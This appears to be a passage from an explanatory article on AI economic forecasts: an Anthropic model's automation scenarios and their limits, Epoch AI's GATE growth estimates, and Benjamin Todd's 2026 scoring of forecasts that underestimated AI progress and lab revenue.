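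The model also leaves out robots. AI affects only cognitive jobs, so the extreme scenario shows rapid office automation, not self-replicating capital. Wages outside cognitive work end up 34% higher than they would be without AI, because builders and electricians are scarce. Growth would slow once AI had taken over the office work, unless AI kept improving or robots began to do the physical work too. The model is therefore weak evidence against an industrial explosion, and its 15% figure is not an estimate of how fast one would be.

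According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so current statistics can't show which is closest to reality.

Other models predict fast growth with a similar amount of automation. In GATE, Epoch AI finds that growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of tasks. AI automates about 27% of work in Anthropic's extreme scenario, so the two models differ less in the growth they predict than in how soon that much automation is plausible.

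### What past forecasts got wrong

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to solve 32% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but by September it solved 94%.

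Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Such underestimates are a good reason to distrust forecasts that put very capable AI decades away, but they are much weaker evidence about GDP. $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of the American economy, and output per hour grew at about its usual pace over the same period, so someone who had badly underestimated AI could still have predicted productivity quite well.
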